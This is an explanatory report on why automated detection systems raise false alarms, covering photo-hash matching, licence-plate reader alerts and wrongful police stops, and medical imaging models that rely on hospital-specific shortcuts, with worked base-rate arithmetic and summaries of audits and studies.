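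In 2021, Apple published test results for a matching system that it later abandoned. Three of 100 million unrelated photographs falsely matched the list. At that rate, a service checking a billion unrelated photographs a day would get about 30 false matches daily. Apple also tested 500,000 pictures of legal adult pornography and found no false matches. By the rule of three, the rate for such pictures could be as high as six per million, which is 200 times the rate measured on the larger set.

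Apple planned to send an account to human reviewers only after about 30 matches. Requiring several matches makes a false alarm far less likely if the errors are independent. It helps less if the matches come from a series of almost identical photographs, because one coincidence can then produce several false matches.

A reviewer can check whether a flagged picture is a copy and whether the original belongs on the list. Neither the hash match nor the review can show who uploaded the picture or whether that person knew what was in it.

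## Licence-plate reading: from misread characters to wrongful stops

A plate number can settle what the red paint of the Alfa Romeo in San Diego could not: which car the camera saw. For that, the software has to read every character correctly and the police records have to be up to date. There are six steps between a passing car and a traffic stop:

1. A camera photographs the vehicle, and software finds the plate in the picture.
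2. A classifier reads each character and, in many systems, the state that issued the plate.
3. A program compares the result with a hot list, which is a list of plates that police want to be alerted to.
4. If the two match, the program sends an alert to a dispatcher or a patrol car.
5. A person compares the photograph with the listed number, and may call the police force that listed it.
6. An officer finds the car, looks at the plate and decides whether to stop it.

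Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* groups the automatic steps into image capture, data analysis and alerts. Flock Safety defines an alert as a match on either the plate or the vehicle's characteristics, such as its make and colour, so some alerts don't depend on the plate.

### From characters to whole plates

If a program reads 99% of characters correctly and its errors are independent, it will read a whole seven-character plate correctly 0.99⁷ = 93% of the time. Small differences per character become large differences per plate:

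| Characters read correctly | Seven-character plates read correctly |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 93.2% |
| 96% | 75.1% |
| 90% | 47.8% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster, because mud or glare can hide several characters at once. If a program misread either every character on a plate or none, getting 99% of characters right would mean getting 99% of plates right. A program that reads 99% of characters correctly may therefore read anywhere from 93% to 99% of plates correctly.

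The program can also misread the issuing state. If it gets the characters right on 93% of plates and, independently, the state right on 97%, it gets both right on 90%. Some plate readers have not checked the state at all. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped a family in a blue SUV because its plate had the same number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The city's police chief told 9News that the readers at intersections recognised only the characters, not the state or type of plate, and that the officers should have confirmed that the car was stolen.

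Even within one state, two vehicles may have the same plate number. According to *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public relations firm Red Banyan, Rhode Island and Massachusetts give the same characters to different types of plate, such as car and trailer plates.

### Why alerts are wrong more often than reads

Suppose a city's cameras read a million plates and get 95% of them right. Suppose also that 100 of the plates belong to wanted cars, and that one misread in 500 produces a number on the hot list.

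| Invented example, one million plates | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted car | 95 | 5 |
| Any other car | 100 | 999,800 |

The cameras misread about 50,000 plates, or 5% of all reads, and one in 500 of these misreads triggers an alert, causing 100 false alerts. The cameras also read 95 of the wanted cars correctly, so 100 of the 195 alerts, or 51%, are false.

One misread in 500 would match if police had listed 200,000 plates and the misreads were spread evenly over 100 million possible numbers. A longer list raises the chance of a match, even if the added cars never come near the city. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

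| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| The cameras read 99% of plates correctly | 99 | 20 | 17% |
| Only 43 wanted cars pass | 41 | 100 | 71% |
| The hot list is twice as long, but no more wanted cars pass | 95 | 200 | 68% |

The first change shows that more accurate reading helps a great deal, but the other two show that the share of wrong alerts can rise sharply even when the cameras stay the same.

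### Roseville's misread alerts

The third row of the table has the same share of wrong alerts as Roseville, California, where 1,011 of 1,427 alerts (71%) were misreads. A camera that reads 95% of plates correctly can therefore produce this share, but so can a much worse camera in a city with more wanted cars. To calculate the accuracy of Roseville's cameras from the 71%, one would also need to know how many plates they read and how many wanted cars passed.

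The alerts date from 2023 and 2024. Carscoops, drawing on police records that Business Insider obtained, reports that the software confused similar characters and that some images were blurry. It read a 9 as an 8 on one innocent driver's plate and so mistook it for a stolen vehicle's. According to Red Banyan, this happened at least six times, and a dispatch supervisor wrote that staff had memorised the plate. In April 2025, a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

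Repeated errors on one car mean that the 1,011 misreads involved fewer than 1,011 vehicles. They could also cause police to miss a stolen car. If the car with the 9 in its plate were stolen, the cameras might keep reading the 9 as an 8. They would then send no alert for the car's real number, and officers might dismiss the alert for the misread number out of habit.

None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest, according to the Roseville Police Department, which requires several checks. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed number to catch misreads, and asks the police force that listed the plate whether it is still wanted, in case the record is out of date. Officers then look for the vehicle, compare its plate with the listed number and read the plate out to the dispatcher. They may make a stop only once the department has confirmed that a criminal violation is still active.

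No stops resulted from the 1,011 misreads, so by the rule of three, the checks could still let through up to about three misreads in 1,000. This good result suggests that a department can protect drivers even from very unreliable alerts. But the checks take staff time, and seven of every ten alerts that the dispatchers checked were useless.

Flock attributes the misreads partly to how Roseville uses its cameras. The city asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of vehicles, and they stand higher and further from the traffic than the company usually recommends. Some of the hardware was also old. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* objects that Flock could have replaced or moved the cameras, since it installs and maintains its own equipment. Flock's explanation is plausible, because a distant plate covers fewer pixels. It could be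 tested by comparing the cameras, since the highest and oldest should misread the largest share of plates if Flock is right.

The city replies that the 71% applies only to automatic alerts, not to searches, in which an officer looks up a vehicle in the stored records. It says officers use searches more often than alerts, and that it is working with Flock to improve accuracy. The city is right that the figure applies only to alerts, but misreads affect searches too, because an officer who searches for a plate will not find the photographs in which the software misread it.

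California has no law requiring police to verify an alert before a stop, so Roseville's checks are its own policy. Jalopnik, citing the Policing Project at New York University, lists Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington as states with such laws.

### Correct reads and wrong records in Los Angeles

*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), from the Los Angeles Police Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports 161 alerts in August and September 2025 for which officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly but later found that the vehicle was not stolen. Over the same two months, alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles and to 74 arrests in 68 stops.

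According to the audit, a plate may stay on a hot list after police have recovered the vehicle. An entry in California's statewide database remains until the force that made it removes it. Entries on the county sheriff's list also have no expiry date, but those that Los Angeles police add by hand expire after three days. The audit does not sort the 161 alerts by cause, so some may have another explanation, but they were largely record-keeping failures that better cameras would not have prevented.

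The inspector general warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. There are several reasons for this:

- The outcomes come only from Axon cameras inside police cars. The software for the cameras on car roofs does not record outcomes.
- Officers can choose only one outcome from a menu. If they choose nothing, the software records "no action taken".
- When several police cars respond to the same vehicle, their officers may record different outcomes. The audit found 1,182 alerts for which the recorded action did not match what had happened.

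The categories also overlap, so the figures can't be converted into shares of all alerts. The alerts involved 5,911 different plates, and the audit counts 4,575 alerts with no action and 1,182 with an inaccurate one. This leaves 154, which is fewer than either the 161 vehicles that were not stolen or the 337 recoveries.

Some accounts of the audit go beyond its findings. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* blames plate readers in its headline and states that police pulled over 161 innocent people. The audit counts alerts and does not record how many of the 161 led to a stop. An officer can also discover that a record is wrong by checking it on the patrol car's computer. The article links the findings to the department's decision to let its contract with Flock expire, but the outcomes came from Axon's cameras. It does include the department's explanation that other police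 forces and vehicle owners are sometimes slow to clear a plate.

Red Banyan defends the cameras and reports that 161 of 498 alerts, about one in three, were false. The 498 is the sum of the 161 false alerts and 337 recoveries, so it leaves out thousands of other alerts. The audit also doesn't show that the cameras read plates accurately, because officers can mark an alert as a misread but the audit doesn't report how many were marked.

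The same confusion between cameras and records appears in other reports. FOX 13 News Utah's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026) describes a Milwaukee woman who lost two jobs after the stop. The headline attributes the stop to a database error, but the summary attributes it to a camera error. The difference matters for preventing further cases, because the camera's maker can fix a misread but usually only the police can correct the list.

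### Three misreads that led to stops

The Institute for Justice analysed 27 cases since 2018, collected from news reports and court records. Machine errors accounted for about a third. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed. In nearly two thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before they noticed the mistake.

One of the machine errors occurred in Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026. A Flock camera misread a digit on an SUV's plate, and officers ordered a couple out at gunpoint and handcuffed them while their six-week-old baby was alone in the back. The officers realised their mistake several minutes later, and one told the couple that the cameras were not "completely perfect". In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a camera read a 7 as a 2. Police detained the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and held him in jail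 for several hours. In both cases, comparing the car's plate with the listed number would have revealed the error.

After a more recent misread, in Gunnison, Colorado, an officer did run checks but went ahead with the stop despite the results. Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026), published on 4 December, draws on the police report and body camera video. Shortly after midnight on 27 September, a woman was driving her 15-year-old daughter and the daughter's friend home from a school bonfire. The officer had a Flock alert on his phone for a stolen vehicle whose plate differed from hers by one character. In his report, he said the picture was blurred because it was dark. He had misread the third character of the plate in the picture as a K, which matched the plate on the car in front of him.

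He asked the dispatcher to check the plate, and the dispatcher found no record of a stolen car. He then asked for another check with the letter O in place of a zero, which also found nothing. He kept following the car, with two sheriff's deputies behind him, and made the stop with his handgun drawn. Then he recognised the daughter from his work at her school and lowered the weapon. One of the deputies told him that he, too, had run the same check and found no record.

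After the family had driven away, the dispatcher told the officer that the stolen plate belonged to a trailer. The vehicle type would have ruled out the match without anyone reading the blurry character. The officer's reading of the plate was weak evidence because he already knew the number in the alert, and someone who expects a K is more likely to see one. The two record checks did not depend on what he expected, and both pointed to an innocent driver.

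The officer patted down only the friend, a Black boy. The mother, who is white, and her daughter, who is Black, both question whether race played a part in the stop. The police department apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts. Gunnison County had voted to end its contract with Flock 12 days before the stop, but the police were still using the cameras.

### Partial plates

Some false alerts come from a deliberate setting. In the summer of 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a car reviewer for days and then detained him and his wife in a shop's car park. He was test-driving a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM. The hot list contained 34 DTM, which 404 Media reports a California police department had entered as stolen.

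Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes Flock's explanation to the reviewer. The software had looked for the characters 34 DTM and found them, and it was not set to reject a plate with extra characters. Flock set it up this way because police forces asked for alerts on incomplete matches, since a witness may remember only part of a plate. The company says it tries to train officers to compare the whole plate.

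Partial matching multiplies the number of cars that can trigger an alert. If any two digits can stand between 34 and DTM, this entry matches 100 plates besides the listed one. That may be worthwhile when a witness saw only part of the plate. When police know the full number, as they usually do for a stolen car, a partial match adds false alerts and can help only if the camera has failed to read some characters. Police could avoid much of the problem by marking each entry as complete or partial, so that the software would require an exact match for the complete ones.

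Whether this was a camera error depends on the definition. Hoggard (2026) calls it one in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, and the Institute for Justice lists it as a misread. Flock says the software read the characters correctly and the matching rule produced the alert. The Institute also lists the Aurora case as a misread, although the plate number in that case was right and the state was wrong.

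### What a list of cases can and cannot show

The Institute's list now has 37 entries, but this is not a count of wrongful stops because it includes Roseville, where no misread led to a stop. The Institute believes the list is an undercount, perhaps by a wide margin, because nobody keeps a full record of such errors. The list also leaves out readers mounted on police cars, which produced the outcomes in the Los Angeles audit.

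A list like this proves that certain failures happen and shows how. It can't give the risk per alert or per driver, because nobody knows how many alerts and stops there were without an error. Most of the cases date from 2023 or later, but the number of cameras and reporters' interest in them have also grown. Most entries involve Flock, but it is also the market leader, so the list doesn't show that its cameras are worse than its competitors'. Stops at gunpoint are more likely to make the news than stops without drawn guns, so guns are probably less common in wrongful stops overall than in the listed cases.

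The share of machine errors is also easy to misinterpret, because it can differ between alerts and wrongful stops. An officer can catch a misread by looking at the car, but an out-of-date record looks just like a valid one until somebody contacts the force that made it. Checks therefore remove a larger share of misreads than of record errors. This is how misreads can make up 71% of the alerts in one city but only about a third of the wrongful stops on a national list.

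Record errors also tend to recur. The list of cases includes three Colorado drivers whom police pulled over repeatedly because officers had mistakenly put their plate numbers on a hot list. In two other cases, police had recovered a stolen rental car but left it on the hot list, and officers then stopped the next customers who rented it.

| What went wrong | Example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
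| The software misread a character | Sherwood, Toledo | Compare the car's plate with the listed number |
| The number was right but the state was wrong | Aurora | Compare the state and type of vehicle |
| Only part of the number matched | Plymouth | Compare the whole number |
| The record was out of date | Los Angeles | Contact the force that made the entry |

Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the Institute found that regularly publishes reports of such errors. In a typical period, data problems led police to release the driver in at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. These reports are more useful than a list of cases because they include justified stops. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025.

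### Wanted cars that pass without an alert

Officers can't catch an error by checking alerts if the system never raised one. This can happen because the camera fails to photograph the plate, the software misreads it, or the plate is not yet on the list. Roseville's police complained of missed vehicles as well as misreads, according to Carscoops.

Licence-plate cameras in Piedmont, California, sent no alert about a stolen car that robbers had used. Piedmont Exedra's *Police issue community alert for armed robbery in Piedmont* (2023) explains that the police force that takes a theft report has to enter it in a statewide database, and that Flock updates its copy every one to two hours. Piedmont's police thought that the theft might not have been in the database in time. Until a theft appears in Flock's copy, even a camera that reads the plate correctly will not trigger an alert.

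A police department can measure how often its cameras miss listed plates by putting the plates of its own cars on a test list and driving the cars past the cameras by day and by night. If 300 passes all produce an alert, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate under those conditions. The test should include plates of different designs and some dirty ones, because a clean police car's plate is easier to read than those on many of the cars police are looking for. To measure the delay in listing stolen cars, the department can compare the time of each theft report with the time the plate reached the cameras' list.

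### What the accuracy claims measure

Flock has at various times claimed an accuracy of anywhere from 93% to 99%, Jalopnik reports. The figures describe different things, and none of them is the share of alerts that are right:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over 98% | Passing vehicles whose plate the camera captures |
| Over 97% | Issuing states that the software identifies correctly |
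| Over 96% | Characters that the software reads correctly, as Red Banyan interprets it |
| 93% | Passing plates that the camera captures accurately |

Flock gave the last figure in a lawsuit. It published the other three for "optimal deployment conditions" but, according to Red Banyan, did not say how it measured them or on how many vehicles.

The figures of 96% and 93% are hard to reconcile. If 96% of characters were read correctly and errors were independent, only 75% of seven-character plates would be fully correct. For 93% of plates to be fully correct, all the wrong characters would have to be on the other 7%. Plates would average 0.28 wrong characters (4% of seven), so misread plates would average about four. That could happen if most of the errors came from plates obscured by mud or a tow bar. But many of the known misreads involve a single character, which suggests that the two figures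 come from different tests or that "OCR accuracy", Flock's term for the 96%, means something other than accuracy per character.

Red Banyan multiplies the three published figures to get the share of passing vehicles with everything right, which is 0.98 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 71%. The share of Roseville's alerts that were wrong is also 71%, but the two figures are unrelated.

Some of the failures behind the 93% figure may be plates that the camera did not record at all, which can cause a missed car but never a false alert. The Institute for Justice concludes that well over a billion of the more than 20 billion reads Flock's cameras make each month must be inaccurate, but this assumes that every failure is a misread. An accuracy claim should therefore report missed plates and misread plates separately.

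Flock also cites independent evaluations. According to APH Networks' *Flock's AI Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates*, the evaluations found that the cameras counted vehicles with 96% accuracy and sorted 92% into the right type. Neither result measures how accurately the cameras read the characters on a plate. IPVM, which tests security equipment, writes that Flock did not respond when asked whether it would allow a joint test. Red Banyan adds that IPVM offered to pay full price for the cameras, but Flock would not sell them.

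A city can run its own test before signing a contract. Flock's guide recommends trying cameras by day and night, in bad weather and glare, at different speeds and on different types of plate. Someone then has to watch a separate video and write down the plate of every passing vehicle, including those the camera missed. With 1,000 vehicles and a result of 93%, the 95% interval is about 1.6 points either way. The city should report results for each camera and count a reading as correct only if the whole plate matches. Testing on local traffic also avoids the duplicates in public plate collections, which can make a plate reader seem more accurate than it is.

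The city should also record every alert during the trial. At one alert for every few thousand vehicles, a test on 1,000 vehicles may produce none, so this part of the trial has to run for weeks or months.

### The British standard

Police plate readers in Britain must meet a national standard, the UK government's *NASPLE v3.5*. It defines a read as the system's interpretation of a registration number, together with the time and place, and requires the record to include any images. A reviewer can then check the software's reading against those images.

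A separate UK government audit standard requires police forces to show that each fixed camera meets the main standard. They must review every camera's deployment once a year and keep the records for two years. Checking each camera matters because one badly placed camera can produce most of a city's misreads while barely affecting the average across cameras.

The UK government's *National ANPR Service compliance dashboard* reports that in the first half of 2024, forces regularly maintained 95% of the country's cameras in line with the standard, and 93% of forces had reviewed their camera network within the past 12 months. These figures come from a survey of the forces themselves. They cover maintenance and reviews, and don't measure how often even well-maintained cameras misread a character, such as a 7 as a 2.

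### What police gain from the cameras

Police justify the cameras mainly by pointing to stolen cars, solved crimes and missing people. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* reports that between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 the cameras helped police recover 154 stolen vehicles, clear 244 criminal cases and find seven missing people. They also helped recover almost $1.8 million in stolen property. The city pays about $75,000 a year for them. According to the page, some or all of its answers come from Flock.

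Licence-plate readers have helped police in some cases. In the City of Boulder's *Victim Found Safe; Suspect Detained in Amber Alert Incident*, police say a man threatened a 16-year-old girl, forced her into his vehicle and drove off. Officers used Flock, along with other leads, to identify and find a possible suspect, and they found the girl safe. In Roseville, a confirmed alert led officers to a wanted person outside a shop where that person had just stolen goods.

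Figures like Raleigh's count every case in which the cameras helped, including any that police would have solved without them. Owners and patrols also find stolen cars, so some of the 154 would have turned up anyway. By contrast, Oak Park's oversight board found no evidence in 2025 that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any investigation there since 2022. Both accounts could be right, since the two places differ in size, crime and number of cameras.

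A better estimate would come from comparing recoveries in similar districts with and without cameras, or before and after a city installs them. It would also include how long police took to find each car, because a car recovered within hours is less likely to have been stripped or used in another crime. The same records should include every stop of an innocent driver, so that a council can compare recoveries with wrongful stops for the same cameras over the same period.

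## Disease diagnosis from images: from test accuracy to patients

A police officer can check a plate alert by looking at the car. A doctor who gets a wrong result about a faint shadow on an X-ray often has nothing so simple to compare it with, so it matters more to find a diagnostic model's errors before it reaches patients. Developers can look for them in four settings:

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
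|---|---|---|
| New images from the training hospital | Whether the model works on other patients there | Whether it recognises the disease or something about the hospital |
| Images from another hospital | Whether its ranking and threshold still work with other scanners and patients | Whether staff can take usable images on a normal working day |
| Daily use in a clinic | Rejected images, delays, and what staff do with the results | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
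| A trial of care with and without the model | Extra cases found, extra false alarms and missed cases | Whether other hospitals would get the same result |

Many models never get past the first two. Hashim and colleagues reviewed 16 publications on bone loss in dental X-rays and found no prospective studies, meaning studies planned before the images were taken. They also searched for randomised trials and found none.

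### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

A much-cited experiment shows how a model can do well in its own hospitals for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and measured AUROC:

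| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves. The combined score was higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1% of the NIH ones. AUROC compares every case with every non-case, and in about 73% of these pairs the case comes from Mount Sinai and the non-case from NIH. A program that scores every Mount Sinai image higher gets all of those pairs right. In another 25% or so, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of them right. That adds up to about 0.86 without any medical knowledge. Zech and colleagues tried such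 a program, and it scored 0.861.

A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left or right, and its style differs between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

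To test whether networks exploit this, the team put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
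| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and, broadly, the worse it did on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by about nine points. The contrast between the columns is more reliable, because all four uneven sets show it.

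The problem remains when a network is trained and tested in a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

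### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Their training sets often took all the COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another, so a network could label the images correctly just by telling the sources apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a set from 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic.

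Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first set also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so different label definitions don't explain it.

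The team then changed the images to see what the networks relied on. They swapped the letters that mark the patient's left or right side between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the image without the disease and divided them by about 280 for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tend to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the networks used these features but not how much each one contributed to overall accuracy.

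DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut can work at the second hospital. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex will have an advantage at both. Zech and colleagues mention chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on drains would identify treated patients in any hospital but miss new patients in the emergency department, who don't have one yet. To detect this, a tester needs to compare patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain with patients who have a drain for another reason.

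How people assemble a collection affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for specific shortcuts in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast alone helped separate positive from negative images. The three collections assembled by medical professionals had neither shortcut, though they could still have others.

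### What newer networks still pick up

Both experiments used an older type of network, but the images still carry the same clues. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network could identify which of four large public collections a chest X-ray came from with near-perfect accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the features it relied on most was wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Such wiring shows that a doctor already suspected an illness.

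*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. For collapsed lungs, its AUROC was 0.840 on images with a chest drain and 0.812 on images without. This is a much smaller gap than an older network's, which scored 0.940 and 0.770, but the non-cases in MedCLIP's first group were also labelled as having drains, so a drain could not help to separate them from the cases. Another program produced the drain labels, and the team found errors in three of the five images they checked.

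Their results on a Spanish collection give a stronger hint of a shortcut. MedCLIP's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.801 on images from Philips machines and 0.852 on images from Imaging Dynamics machines, but 0.875 on all of them together, higher than on either alone, as in the pneumonia experiment. Of the 82 cases, 78 came from Philips machines, while the non-cases were split almost evenly between the two makes. The published figures imply that the network ranked a Philips case above an Imaging Dynamics non-case between 94% and 99% of the time, much more often than it ranked a case above a non-case from the same make of machine. With so few cases, this evidence is only suggestive.

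Networks trained on huge collections of tissue slides, often called pathology foundation models, also encode which hospital a slide came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 of them on small image tiles from lymph nodes. A simple program using only the models' embeddings could identify the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy and tell tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy.

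Since information about both tissue type and hospital is present, the team measured which is stronger. For each tile, they calculated the average distance a to the five nearest tiles with the same tissue type from other hospitals, and the average distance b to the five nearest tiles with the other tissue type from the same hospital. The margin is (b − a) / (b + a). If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the margin is 0.2, and tissue type matters more than hospital. Swapping the two distances gives a margin of −0.2, which means hospital matters more.

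| Network | Median margin | Tiles where hospital matters at least as much as tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI | −0.03 | 65% |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B, trained on ordinary photographs | 0.05 | 35% |

Thirteen of the 20 networks had a positive median, but all of them had some tiles where the hospital dominated. Eleven had a lower median than DINOv2-B, so training on pathology slides does not by itself solve the problem. Grisi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on sets in which hospital and diagnosis were correlated to varying degrees. Networks with higher margins lost less accuracy as the correlation grew stronger.

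A network can recognise which hospital an image came from without using that information for the diagnosis, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. In one experiment it cites, researchers removed most of the hospital information from UNI's embeddings. The AUROC for naming the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while that for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Removing such information can also do harm, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are. The errors themselves are better evidence of a shortcut. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that mistakes about the type of cancer were not random, and traced them to images of other cancers from the same hospital. A search for similar pathology cases can make the same error.

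*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compares seven networks on 14 kinds of soft tissue tumour. The newer foundation models did better than older networks, both on slides from the institution that supplied the training set and on slides from elsewhere. But even the best lost 6% to 10% in accuracy on slides that other institutions had stained. Adding a few of those slides to the training set closed much of the gap, which is a simple remedy for a hospital that can supply them.

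### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still miss nearly all the cases. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays, chose a threshold for each finding there, and tested both networks on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. On average, AUROC fell only slightly at Stanford, from 0.857 to 0.824 for the first network, and it rose in Hanoi. The thresholds did much worse at Stanford:

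| Finding, first network | Sensitivity at NIH | Sensitivity at Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 42.4% | 0.8% (1 of 121 cases) |
| Enlarged heart | 40.9% | 13.6% (30 of 220 cases) |

The AUROC for both findings was still above 0.82 at Stanford. Ill patients still scored higher than most healthy ones, but nearly all the ill patients now scored below the threshold.

Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found the same problem with tuberculosis. They chose thresholds that gave 95% sensitivity on one collection for four models that score an X-ray by how well it fits a written description. In 16 tests on other images, sensitivity stayed at 95% or more only four times. They also trained an ordinary network, which reached an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out images from the collection it was trained on and 0.629 on each of two others. Removing every image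 that might be a near-duplicate narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

A hospital can choose its own threshold if it has enough patients with the disease. If a model detects 45 of 50 local cases, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. Where 1% of patients have the disease, collecting 50 cases takes about 5,000 patients.

A new threshold can't help if the ranking fails as well. Hua and Zhou's method for making oral cancer detection less sensitive to staining differences reached an AUROC of 90.6% on images with computer-simulated stains from five hospitals. On slides from 150 patients at other institutions, their method and all the others they tried did no better than chance. They attribute this to magnification, because the new images showed a different amount of tissue. The simulation changed only the colours, so it could not have revealed a problem with magnification.

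Some products show a heat map of the areas that influenced the result, so that doctors can see when a model relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether this works. On findings that radiologists had also located, the hottest point fell inside the right area 57.5% of the time for the first network and 38.1% for the second, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The team also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to a program that predicted errors from the model's confidence improved AUROC by at most about 0.01 at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made predictions for the first network worse.

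The confidence score itself was more useful. In Hanoi, 57% of the first network's alarms were false, compared with 42% among the half with scores furthest above the threshold. Keeping only that half is an improvement, but it still leaves many false alarms and sets aside half of the flagged findings.

### Healthy controls and sick ones

Telling tuberculosis from a healthy lung is easier than telling it from pneumonia, so a test that uses only healthy people for comparison flatters a model. Akhtar and colleagues measured by how much. They scored the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays against 800 healthy people, then against 800 people with other illnesses:

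| Model | AUROC against healthy people | AUROC against people with other illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 |
| OpenCLIP, a general model | 0.602 | 0.527 |

MedSigLIP did better when the controls were healthy people, and CheXficient did better when they were ill. Both tests used the same tuberculosis images and the same number of controls, so the whole difference in results comes from who the controls were.

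When a test mixes the two groups of controls, the AUROC is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each group. MedSigLIP scores 0.80 with equal numbers of each and 0.92 if 90% of the controls are healthy. Test designers can therefore change the result substantially without changing the model. The right mix is the one in the clinic where the model will be used, and most people who get a chest X-ray because of a cough are not completely healthy.

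On X-rays from Vietnam, MedSigLIP's AUROC for tuberculosis was 0.918 against people with no findings but 0.331 against people with pneumonia. About two times in three, a pneumonia patient got a higher tuberculosis score than a tuberculosis patient. Part of the problem may be the written description of the negative class, which included the phrase "a normal chest x-ray without tuberculosis". A lung with pneumonia doesn't fit that description well, so the models' scores may have reflected how abnormal a lung looked.

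### Error rates for different patients

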